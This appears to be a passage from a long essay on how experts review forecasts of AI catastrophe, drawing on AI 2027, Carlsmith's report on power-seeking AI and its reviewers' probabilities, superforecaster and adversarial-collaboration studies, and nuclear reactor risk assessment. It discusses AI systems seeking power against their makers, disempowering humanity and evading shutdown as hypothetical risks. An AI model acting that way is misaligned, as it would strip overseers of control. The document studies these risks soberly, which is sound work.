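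The first condition is a sufficiently regular environment, in which the signs an expert can observe have a stable relationship with what happens next. Outcomes can still be uncertain, as in poker, where a good player's bets pay off more often than a bad player's. The second condition is a proper chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. Kahneman and Klein explain that people often feel confident because their information fits together well, even if the information is poor. Scenario writers spend months making the parts of their story fit together, so a reviewer may feel confident about it for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy.

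Scenarios contain five kinds of claim, from present facts to the assumption that nothing important is missing, and the conditions hold much better for some than for others. A security engineer who regularly tests companies' defences soon learns whether she judged them correctly. A chip specialist may meet both conditions when he estimates how many advanced processors a manufacturer will ship next quarter, because he can follow orders and factory capacity and sees the result within months. His estimate of China's supply three years ahead also depends on export controls, smuggling and perhaps a war. He has had far less practice at predicting those, and any feedback comes late.

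Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal. For example, an auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Neither the professional nor an observer can easily tell where the skill ends. So a chip specialist who comments on a whole scenario may feel as sure about China's chip supply in three years as about next quarter's shipments.

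Claims about mechanisms vary in the same way. People who investigate leaks have seen many insiders steal secrets, but very few people have watched China's leaders decide how to respond to a rival's technology, and those few seldom talk about it. Nobody meets either condition for predicting what a superintelligence would do, because no expert has practised making such predictions and no one knows which features of today's models, if any, would be reliable signs of its behaviour.

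To train an intuition about the whole path, a reviewer would have to judge the likelihood of many scenarios and see how they turned out over several years. A sense that nothing is missing from a story is even harder to train, because the reviewer learns of an omission only when it surprises her, and the next one may be nothing like it.

Kahneman and Klein treat long-term political forecasting as impossible, partly because Tetlock's experts had done no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Later evidence is somewhat more favourable to experts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined judgements from 1988 and 1997 about risks over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. However, the team deliberately chose things that change slowly, whereas AI 2027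 describes a world that changes beyond recognition within a year.

The two conditions matter less when a reviewer gives a calculation that others can check, as titotal did. If a reviewer writes only that a step "feels right", readers need to know what experience that feeling is based on.

### The case for detail

Tversky and Kahneman argued that a forecast's value depends on how informative it would be if true as well as on its chance of being true. A detailed story can therefore be more useful than a vague one, even if every added detail makes it less likely. For example, a forecast that inflation will be between 6 and 9% may be more useful than one of 3 to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right.

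Lifland described the same trade-off on AXRP in August 2026. He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working things out in detail produces specific hypotheses that are worth having even when each is improbable. The team wanted AI 2027 to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. It tried to write what it thought most likely on the most important points, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned and how involved the government would get, but then had to fill in many details it considered unlikely.

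One of these was what the AIs would want. In the story, they come to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any goal. Lifland recalled that the team gave this only perhaps a 10 or 20% chance, but made itself choose something definite. A reviewer can therefore call those goals plausible without disagreeing with people who think them improbable, including the team.

Writing out the details can also expose gaps. Lifland said that the team tried to write a hopeful ending in which a pause of two or three months was not enough to make AI safe. They couldn't find political assumptions that would realistically allow a longer pause, so in the published ending a short pause happens to be enough. An author who had written only "the world then slows down" might never have noticed the difficulty.

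Kokotajlo gave another example in *forecasts vs. fiction*, from one of the team's exercises. Players used their advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors, which the authors had not thought of. Two governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether they were keeping a treaty. The president also used the lie detectors to test his own officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. An arms-control specialist can learn something from this without believing it will happen. The same applies to a whole scenario. After reading about the theft in AI 2027, a company can decide to protect its models better even if it thinks the ending is absurd.

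Detail also makes a forecast easier to contradict. Kokotajlo recalls that an early draft had California passing SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The bill failed while the team was still writing, so they changed the story to one without meaningful regulation. The bill's failure would not have contradicted a vaguer line about "growing pressure for regulation", so nobody would have learned anything from that line.

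Detail gives both critics and admirers the wrong idea of what the authors believe. In AI 2027, Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election. Kokotajlo said the team had asked people in Washington, including congressional staff, but nobody knew, so it picked its best guess. Readers told that policy experts had reviewed the scenario could easily have assumed that those experts supported this prediction.

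The features that make scenarios useful for reaching the public also make them risky as evidence. Lifland said that a scenario makes a future feel more pressing or real than an abstract argument does, and Tetlock's results with experts suggest that it can also make that future feel more probable. Kokotajlo hopes that a tree of scenarios would weaken the illusion of certainty that a single one creates. It might, if readers assigned the branches probabilities that added up to 100%. But if they considered one vivid branch at a time, they might overestimate the probability of every branch, as Tetlock's experts did with possible futures for Canada.

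### Better questions for reviewers

Small changes to a question can prevent many conjunction errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a British Columbia health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher one. The error rate fell to 31% when they first asked what percentage were over 55, to 25% when they asked "how many of the 100 participants" instead of for percentages, and to 11% when they made both changes.

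Scenario authors can use the same approach. Instead of asking whether the theft of February 2027 is plausible, they could ask:

- Before you read the story, how likely do you think it is that a state will steal a leading American model by the end of 2027?
- Out of 100 futures in which China is six months behind in early 2027, in how many does it steal such a model that year? In how many futures out of 100 is China six months behind in the first place?
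- What else could happen instead, and how would you divide 100% among the theft, those alternatives and "something I haven't thought of"?
- Which is the first step that you would bet against at even odds?
- Have you predicted events of this kind before, and how soon did you find out whether you were right?

Splitting a story into many stages can make the final probability too low, so the question about the 100 futures needs some care. The answers to the first question are useful only if the authors collect them before sending out the draft. With enough reviewers, the authors could also repeat the Istanbul experiment by asking half of them about the outcome alone and the other half about the outcome at the end of the story. If the second group gives the higher probability, either the story described a route to the outcome that the first group overlooked, or it misled its readers. The authors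 could then ask the first group whether they had considered that route.

Forecasters could collect objections with Klein's "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. Kahneman and Klein recommend it because people think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain, and because organisations tend to suppress doubts once they have committed to a plan. Reviewers could imagine that it is 2030 and that the scenario went wrong in its first year. They should give their probabilities beforehand, though, because imagining the failure may also make it seem more likely.

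## What is learned when reviewers publish their own probabilities?

Of the reviewers of AI 2027, only the forecasters at FutureSearch published probabilities alongside it. The reviewers of an earlier report did publish theirs. In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, released a draft report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to comment on the draft and assign their own probabilities to its premises. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the reviews, his replies and a table of everyone's estimates.

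### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make plans and carry them out. And they understand the world well enough to predict what they could do with power over people. His premises all concern the period up to 2070, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

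1. **Timelines (65%).** It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. **Incentives (80%).** There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power against their makers' wishes than to build ones that do, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
4. **High-impact failures (65%).** Some deployed systems will seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage.
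5. **Disempowerment (40%).** The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe (95%).** That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying the six figures gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all the premises. He also warned readers not to take the number too seriously. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

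*Alignment report reviewer questions* contains the questionnaire that the reviewers answered, along with the researcher Ben Garfinkel's answers. The organisers asked what the reviewers found unclear or unconvincing and requested a rough probability for each premise. They explained that they preferred even rough numbers to words such as "plausible" or "significant risk".

### Twelve reviewers' estimates

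The table lists the reviewers from least to most worried. Each column but the last gives the probability of one premise, assuming the earlier premises are true. The last column gives the reviewer's overall probability of catastrophe by 2070.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Alignment difficulty | Disempowerment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous academic computer scientist | over 99%, or possibly over 0.99% | no answer | far below 1% | below 0.001% |
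| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 80% | 90% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
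| Nate Soares | 85% | 95% | 95% for premises 4 to 6 together | above 77% |

The two middle estimates are 2% and 3.5%, so the median is just under 3%. The mean is about 17%, but it would be 6% without Kokotajlo and Soares, whose estimates make up 70% of the total. The geometric mean is about 1%, but it would be over 2.5% without Thorstad, because a single tiny estimate lowers it a lot. A journalist could therefore accurately report the reviewers' estimate of the risk as 1%, 3% or 17%, depending on which average they chose.

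A reader who thinks each reviewer is equally likely to have the right probability should use the mean, while one who suspects that the extreme answers are mistakes would do better with the median. Neither average describes the opinion of experts in general, because Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

These opinions are old and date from different times. Carlsmith added Lifland's review in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to more than 10%. Aschenbrenner had given only a 25% chance that the systems in question would be feasible by 2070, but in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* he argued that AI might plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. His 0.5% reflects a view of timelines that he has since abandoned.

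### Where the reviewers disagreed

The reviewers' probabilities range from 10% (Wallace) to over 90% on timelines, and from 0.1% (Thorstad) to 95% (Soares) on alignment difficulty. Because the reviewers gave a separate figure for each premise, a reader can work out how much each disagreement matters.

Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2%, but for very different reasons that the totals alone would not show. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build such systems by 2070. If they did become feasible, his other answers imply a risk of about 17%, twice the 8% that Carlsmith's answers imply. The engineer gave the systems a 90% chance of being feasible and thought alignment would probably be difficult, but put the chance of a trillion-dollar failure at only 10%, partly because smaller accidents would serve as warnings. News that the systems were about to arrive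 would therefore raise Wallace's estimate at least eightfold but barely change the engineer's.

Small differences on individual premises can also compound into a large one. Lifland's 30% is 74 times Garfinkel's 0.4%, although their answers never differ by more than a factor of five on any one premise, because Lifland gave the higher figure on all six. In Thorstad's case, two answers account for nearly all of the distance between his estimate and the others, so a critic who wants to change his mind can start with those. If he had given Carlsmith's 40% for both alignment difficulty and disempowerment, his total would have been 0.7% instead of 0.00002%. Thorstad wanted a better argument that AI systems with all sorts of goals would seek power, and he doubted that humanity's loss of power would be permanent.

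The written comments sometimes show that it is unclear what a reviewer's number means. It is unclear from the summary of the anonymous computer scientist's review whether the timelines figure was over 99% or over 0.99%, a hundredfold difference. According to the summary, this reviewer may also have misread the last premise. Garfinkel was unsure what would count as disempowerment, and asked about a world like the one in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where computer emulations of human brains run the economy. Carlsmith replied that this would depend on whether the emulations were human in the relevant sense and on how deliberately people had handed over power. Two reviewers who both said 50% for this premise may therefore have been predicting different events.

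The reviewers had also read Carlsmith's figures before they gave their own. Four of the 11 who answered the question about incentives gave exactly his 80%, and Aschenbrenner gave the same figures as Carlsmith for premises 2, 3 and 4. These reviewers may have agreed with him after careful thought, or kept his number because they had no strong reason to change it. A reviewer who gave a very different figure therefore tells readers more than one who repeated his. Garfinkel said he would have changed his mind more if he hadn't already met many of the arguments in earlier drafts and in conversations with Carlsmith.

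The published exchanges also contain evidence missing from the numbers. One disagreement concerned warning shots, meaning AI failures bad enough to alarm the world but not to end it. Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought they would be rare, because an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to able to kill everyone. He also expected governments to waste any warning, as he thought they had done with Covid-19 by failing to stop risky virus experiments. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed out that much smaller disasters, at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, had changed how people treated nuclear power. He also said he was considering changing his probability of disempowerment to reflect a closer link between trillion-dollar damage and total loss of control.

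### The multi-stage fallacy

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, also objected to the method. Someone who wants to sound reasonably uncertain will give each premise a probability of around 50%. Multiplying three such premises gives 12.5%, and multiplying six gives about 1.6%, so the number of premises an author chooses can determine the answer regardless of the evidence about AI. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% falls between these figures, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected this effect, which he and Kokotajlo call the multi-stage fallacy.

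People who multiply probabilities are supposed to imagine at each step that the earlier ones have already happened, which is hard to do. For example, a forecaster might think it equally likely that governments will handle AI well or badly, and that each of two successive failures has a 20% chance if they handle it well and an 80% chance if they handle it badly. Each failure then looks 50% likely, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But if the first failure occurs, governments are probably handling AI badly, and the chance of the second rises to 68%, so the correct answer is 34%. The gap grows with more steps.

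Soares tested himself on two versions of the argument. For a three-premise version he answered 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then gave quick figures for all six premises, which multiply to 69%. He thought even 77% was too low, because he had not fully corrected for the effect and because some catastrophes would not fit the premises.

Soares also showed that the result depends on which outcome is treated as requiring several conditions to hold. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and the researchers are competent and careful. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival. He recommended writing out both the argument for catastrophe and the argument for survival, and trying to reconcile them.

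Carlsmith replied that some claims do require several separate things to happen. If someone predicts that a person will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating him, it is right to multiply the probabilities. Authors need to split an argument where its real uncertainties lie, and if one factor drives several steps, they should make it a premise. He thought the case for catastrophe had at least three such parts: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. Reasonable people could be unsure about each for different reasons. Carlsmith doubted that survival required all three of Soares's conditions, since humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare.

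Carlsmith had also tried a version with three premises himself, giving them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he already knew the answer he had reached with six. He admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original premises and that the exercise probably did little to remove the bias.

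The reviewers' own answers give some support to Soares. Garfinkel wrote in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that he was surprised when his figures multiplied to only 0.4%, since he would have predicted closer to a couple of per cent. Kokotajlo's figures multiply to 44%, well below the 65% he gave overall. For both men, and for Soares, the product was lower than their direct judgement. However, this shows only that the two ways of answering disagree. As the Istanbul experiment suggests, a direct judgement of a vivid story can be too high. When a reviewer gives both numbers, as Kokotajlo did, readers can at least see how far apart they are.

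### Superforecasters judge the same premises

Carlsmith's reviewers were mostly philosophers and AI researchers, and few had a measured record as forecasters. Open Philanthropy therefore recommended a $231,000 contract with the company Good Judgment for a review by superforecasters, people whose past probability forecasts had proved unusually accurate. Twenty-one of them wrote reviews and answered nearly the same questionnaire. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. Good Judgment took the median of everyone's last forecast in May 2023.

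| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that dangerous systems would exist and be hard to align, but they also expected people to limit the damage. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, while their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. An expert in machine learning has no obvious advantage on the last three, which are largely about how companies and governments respond to accidents.

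Multiplying all six medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of the superforecasters' overall 1%. Taking medians can produce such a gap by itself, although the gap looks like the multi-stage fallacy again. Suppose one person gives two premises 90% and 40%, a second gives them 40% and 90%, and a third gives both 40%. The median for each premise is 40%, so the product of the medians is 16%, but two of the three people have a product of 36%. The questionnaire addressed the issue more directly, since it included a question for each superforecaster about whether multiplying gave a different answer from judging the catastrophe as a whole.

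The exercise had the same trouble with definitions as the first one. One participant gave two sets of forecasts because there were two ways to understand what the AI systems had to know about power, and Carlsmith averaged the two sets. The spreadsheet listed another participant as answering 0.01% to several questions, but Carlsmith thought the written review supported "no answer" in one place and "less than 0.5%" in another. Nobody could have spotted this without the text. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that the kind of AI systems Carlsmith described would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by then. The two answers are compatible because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith wondered whether the difference justified so large a gap.

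Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little after seeing these results. He had read the superforecasters' arguments and found few of them persuasive. He was unsure how far to trust their numbers on questions about the distant future, where their record is less well established. He had also already assumed that many thoughtful people would be less worried than he was. He saw even less reason to defer on the last premise, because whether a world run by AI systems would be a catastrophe is largely a question of ethics. But he accepted that he had to lower his estimate somewhat, since higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried.

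### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

Published probabilities show where two groups disagree, but the groups might converge if they had time to explain their reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023, after a large gap between experts and superforecasters appeared in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the project an adversarial collaboration, meaning that people who disagree work together to find out why.

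The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The worried participants were all specialists, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

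The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group's estimate fell by five percentage points, but not entirely because of the sceptics' arguments. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had been paying more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. At the end, the worried group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

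Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding alone does not explain their disagreement. They largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how quickly AI would move far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

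The groups were much closer when the institute asked about several very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of them, and the sceptics gave 30%. When asked by what year AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. The sceptics did see a risk from AI, which their forecasts for 2100 alone might not show. Several called their own estimates worryingly high, and one said that a 1% risk would be high.

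The institute also asked the participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these would have an answer by 2030. For at least half the people in each group, at least one question was 5 to 10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a worried participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% picks an event that she thinks has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it does not, it rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates must average 25%, because someone who expects to become less worried should already be less worried. For a sceptic at 1%, an equally informative question might lead to 3.4% or 0.4%.

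One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments, but a demonstration like this would increase their concern. If AI progressed for years without one, the worried group would worry slightly less. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, on average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of the disagreement will probably remain in 2030, whatever the two groups could agree to check by then.

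Other questions mattered to only one side. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and about AI systems that visibly tried to gain power. The economic effects of AI, though often discussed, were weak cruxes for both. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence. But if everyone in a group is waiting for the others to change their minds, their opinions are less independent than their separate forecasts suggest.

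Some of the disagreement had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Each way of thinking has succeeded on some questions and failed on others, so it is hard to know how far to trust either one here.

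The study was small, and the institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how experts with moderate views would have reacted. But it does show that long consultation can fail to produce agreement. The two groups still disagreed after eighty hours, far more time than most reviewers spend on a draft.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

All these reviewers had little to lose by giving a careless number, since nobody could score it for decades. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a way to reward care without waiting for the outcome. The organisers set up at least two groups of skilled forecasters and pay each forecaster according to how closely they predict the other group's median. A 2021 Astral Codex Ten post, *Mantic Monday 11/15*, explains why this might work. The groups can't agree on an answer in advance, so each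 forecaster has to guess what the others will settle on. If they all expect one another to aim for the truth, the best guess is the most accurate forecast they can make.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did have answers. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and scored others on what happened, using a rule that gives people the best expected score when they report their real beliefs. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. This suggests that predicting one's peers can motivate people as well as predicting events does. However, the test only works on questions that resolve, and forecasters have had practice with many questions of that kind, so the result can't show that they know anything about superintelligence for their peers to predict.

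The main weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it can reward a widely shared error. Suppose a famous report has convinced most forecasters that an event has a 30% chance, but one forecaster has found a mistake in the report and correctly believes the chance is 10%. If the organisers use the Brier score to compare her forecast with what happens, her expected penalty is 0.09 for answering 10% and 0.13 for answering 30%, so she does better by reporting her true belief. Under reciprocal scoring, she is judged against the other group's median, which will be 30%, so she does best by repeating a number she knows is wrong. titotal would have been in this position if someone had paid him to predict what the reviewers of AI 2027 thought of its timelines model. The organisers could reduce the problem by letting forecasters share their arguments first, since the median will move if everyone can see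 the mistake. But a forecaster with a correct hunch that she can't explain would still get a worse score for reporting it.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, suggests using the method alongside ordinary accuracy scores and extending it beyond probabilities. Forecasters could also predict which questions their peers would find most informative, which explanations most insightful and which policies most effective at reducing a risk. Scenario authors, who now judge for themselves which of a hundred comments deserve attention, could use such predictions to decide.

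The organisers still have to decide whose median to score answers against. If the Forecasting Research Institute had paid each group for predicting the other's final median, the sceptics would have won by answering 20% and the worried group by answering 0.12%. Both groups might have done well after eight weeks of discussion, and their scores would have measured how well each knew the other's views.

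## How is expert judgement used on accidents too rare to observe?

Experts' judgements of reactor safety have to be checked without waiting for a core to melt. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by paying forecasters to predict one another's forecasts, but safety engineers usually look for a part of the problem they can check now. They may break an accident down into smaller failures that happen often enough to count, or test the experts on questions with known answers.

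### Building an accident out of small failures

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission set out to estimate the risk of serious accidents at nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study. Earlier estimates of the probability of such accidents had been wildly inconsistent, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Stephen Hanauer, a commission official, agreed to the attempt but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

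Operating experience alone could not show how likely a core melt was. Even by 1978, the largest commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years in total, without a core melt. If the chance of a melt were as high as 1 in 100 per reactor-year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time (0.99³⁰⁰). The record could rule out much higher chances, but it could hardly distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

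Rasmussen's team therefore drew two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as a loss of cooling, and works back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. The team then assigned probabilities to the events in the diagrams and combined those probabilities.

Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in ten years and has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start 1 time in 100. If the generators fail independently, the probability of losing all power is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 per year. But if a common cause failure, such as a flood or a botched repair, disables both generators 1 time in 1,000, the probability rises to about 1 in 9,000 per year. Similarly, reviewers who rely on the same source can all make the same mistake.

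Where the team had no good data, it asked experienced engineers to judge the probability of individual steps. It then calculated the chance of a core melt from the steps, rather than asking anyone to judge it directly. The result was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, which the team thought might be wrong by a factor of five.

The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known as WASH-1400, in October 1975. In its press release, the Commission described the study as realistic and objective, and put the chance that a reactor accident would kill a given person living near a plant at one in five billion per year.

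### What the Lewis group could check

After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings, the commission appointed seven outside reviewers in July 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. They included past critics and defenders of the study. They worked for a year, heard testimony from industry and critics, and had the full cooperation of the commission's staff. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method as an advance but found serious faults in how the team had applied it.

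In one calculation, the team needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. It had evidence that a single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together one time in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred causes the other two rods to fail, all three fail together one time in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these figures, which is one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given one in two million, which is 500 times as high. The reviewers saw no good reason to prefer either average and wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

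Real evidence later became available for the shutdown system as a whole. During a test at a German reactor, operators found the system out of action, the only such failure in 659 reactor-years. Lewis and colleagues assumed that, with monthly tests, such a fault would go undetected for two weeks on average. They put the chance that the system would fail when needed at about 1 in 17,000, four to five times the study's estimate.

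The reviewers also examined the team's analysis of a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, which disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. After five and a half hours, the last four working relief valves failed because their shared tank of compressed air was empty. The team treated the time of this failure as random and calculated a 63% chance that it would have happened sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

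The reviewers could not say whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, because some errors made reactors look safer than they were and others made them look more dangerous. For example, the team had given little credit to operators who improvise well in an emergency, as those at Browns Ferry had done, which made reactors look more dangerous. The reviewers were sure only that a factor of five understated the uncertainty, and they could not say by how much. In a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

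Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* drew on earlier reviews for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which power companies fund. It concluded that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12 and made its error bars 13 times too small. Two careful reviews therefore agreed that the study understated its uncertainty, but disagreed about whether anyone could tell if it had overstated or understated the risk.

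### Why earlier reviewers had found less

The commission had already received more than 1,800 pages of comments on the 1974 draft of WASH-1400, but Lewis and colleagues called the review process defective. The final report was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and reviewers had to go from one appendix to another to follow a calculation. Many of the people competent to check it worked for the reactor industry and may have been reluctant to criticise it. The study's staff sometimes evaded good objections. One company told Lewis's group that 34 of the 45 deficiencies it had found in the draft remained in the final version.

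Hardly anyone had commented on the treatment of human error, although the result depended heavily on it. This surprised the group, but none of its members had professional expertise in the subject either, so it had to rely on a survey of specialists. The specialists thought the estimates were well done, but the group added that nobody had carried out a substantive review. As with AI 2027's timelines model, an important part of the work had gone almost unexamined despite many comments.

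On 18 January 1979, the commission's chairman sent Congress a new policy statement (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, the part most policymakers had read, and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It kept the method, and staff could still use the study to compare designs or decide which kinds of accident deserved more attention, as long as they took the criticisms into account. The commission also ordered staff to send the Lewis report to everyone known to have received the study and to enclose it with any further copies.

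### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to a reactor's steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened and then stuck, letting cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped.

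The accident combined an interruption to normal operation, a small leak of coolant and human error. WASH-1400 had identified all three as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained six months earlier that the commission's research and regulation did not reflect this. The study had therefore given regulators a useful warning about which kinds of failure to examine, even though they could not trust its estimate of total risk.

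The accident also gave some evidence about the overall rate of core melts. Suppose American plants had accumulated 500 reactor-years by then. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt was 2.5%, and at ten times that rate it was 22%. One accident thus favours the higher rate by about nine to one. That is substantial evidence against the original estimate, but it doesn't establish the true rate, and it may be better evidence about some reactors than others. Rasmussen's team had studied only two reactors in detail, both different in design from Three Mile Island, and extended the results to 98 more.

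A reviewer of a scenario may be in the same position as the Lewis group. She doesn't need to know the right answer to show that a calculation is arbitrary, that two steps share a cause or that the stated range is too narrow, and showing these things doesn't give her the right answer.

### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

Engineers must also decide how much shaking a nuclear plant should withstand. Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, and specialists disagree about what causes them. Two major studies in 1989 combined the judgements of many experts to estimate the hazard at the region's nuclear sites. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) covered most of the same ones. The two studies' mean estimates differed significantly at most sites, but their medians were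 much closer.

A single expert can produce this pattern. If four experts put the annual chance of severe shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the median is 1 in 100,000 but the mean is about 1 in 4,800. Two teams with the same four experts could reach very different means depending on whom they chose as the fifth.

The commission, EPRI and the US Department of Energy set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee in 1993 to improve the procedure. Robert Budnitz, a former member of the Lewis group, chaired it. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) concluded that studies disagreed mainly because of how they gathered and combined judgements, and less because of the earth science.

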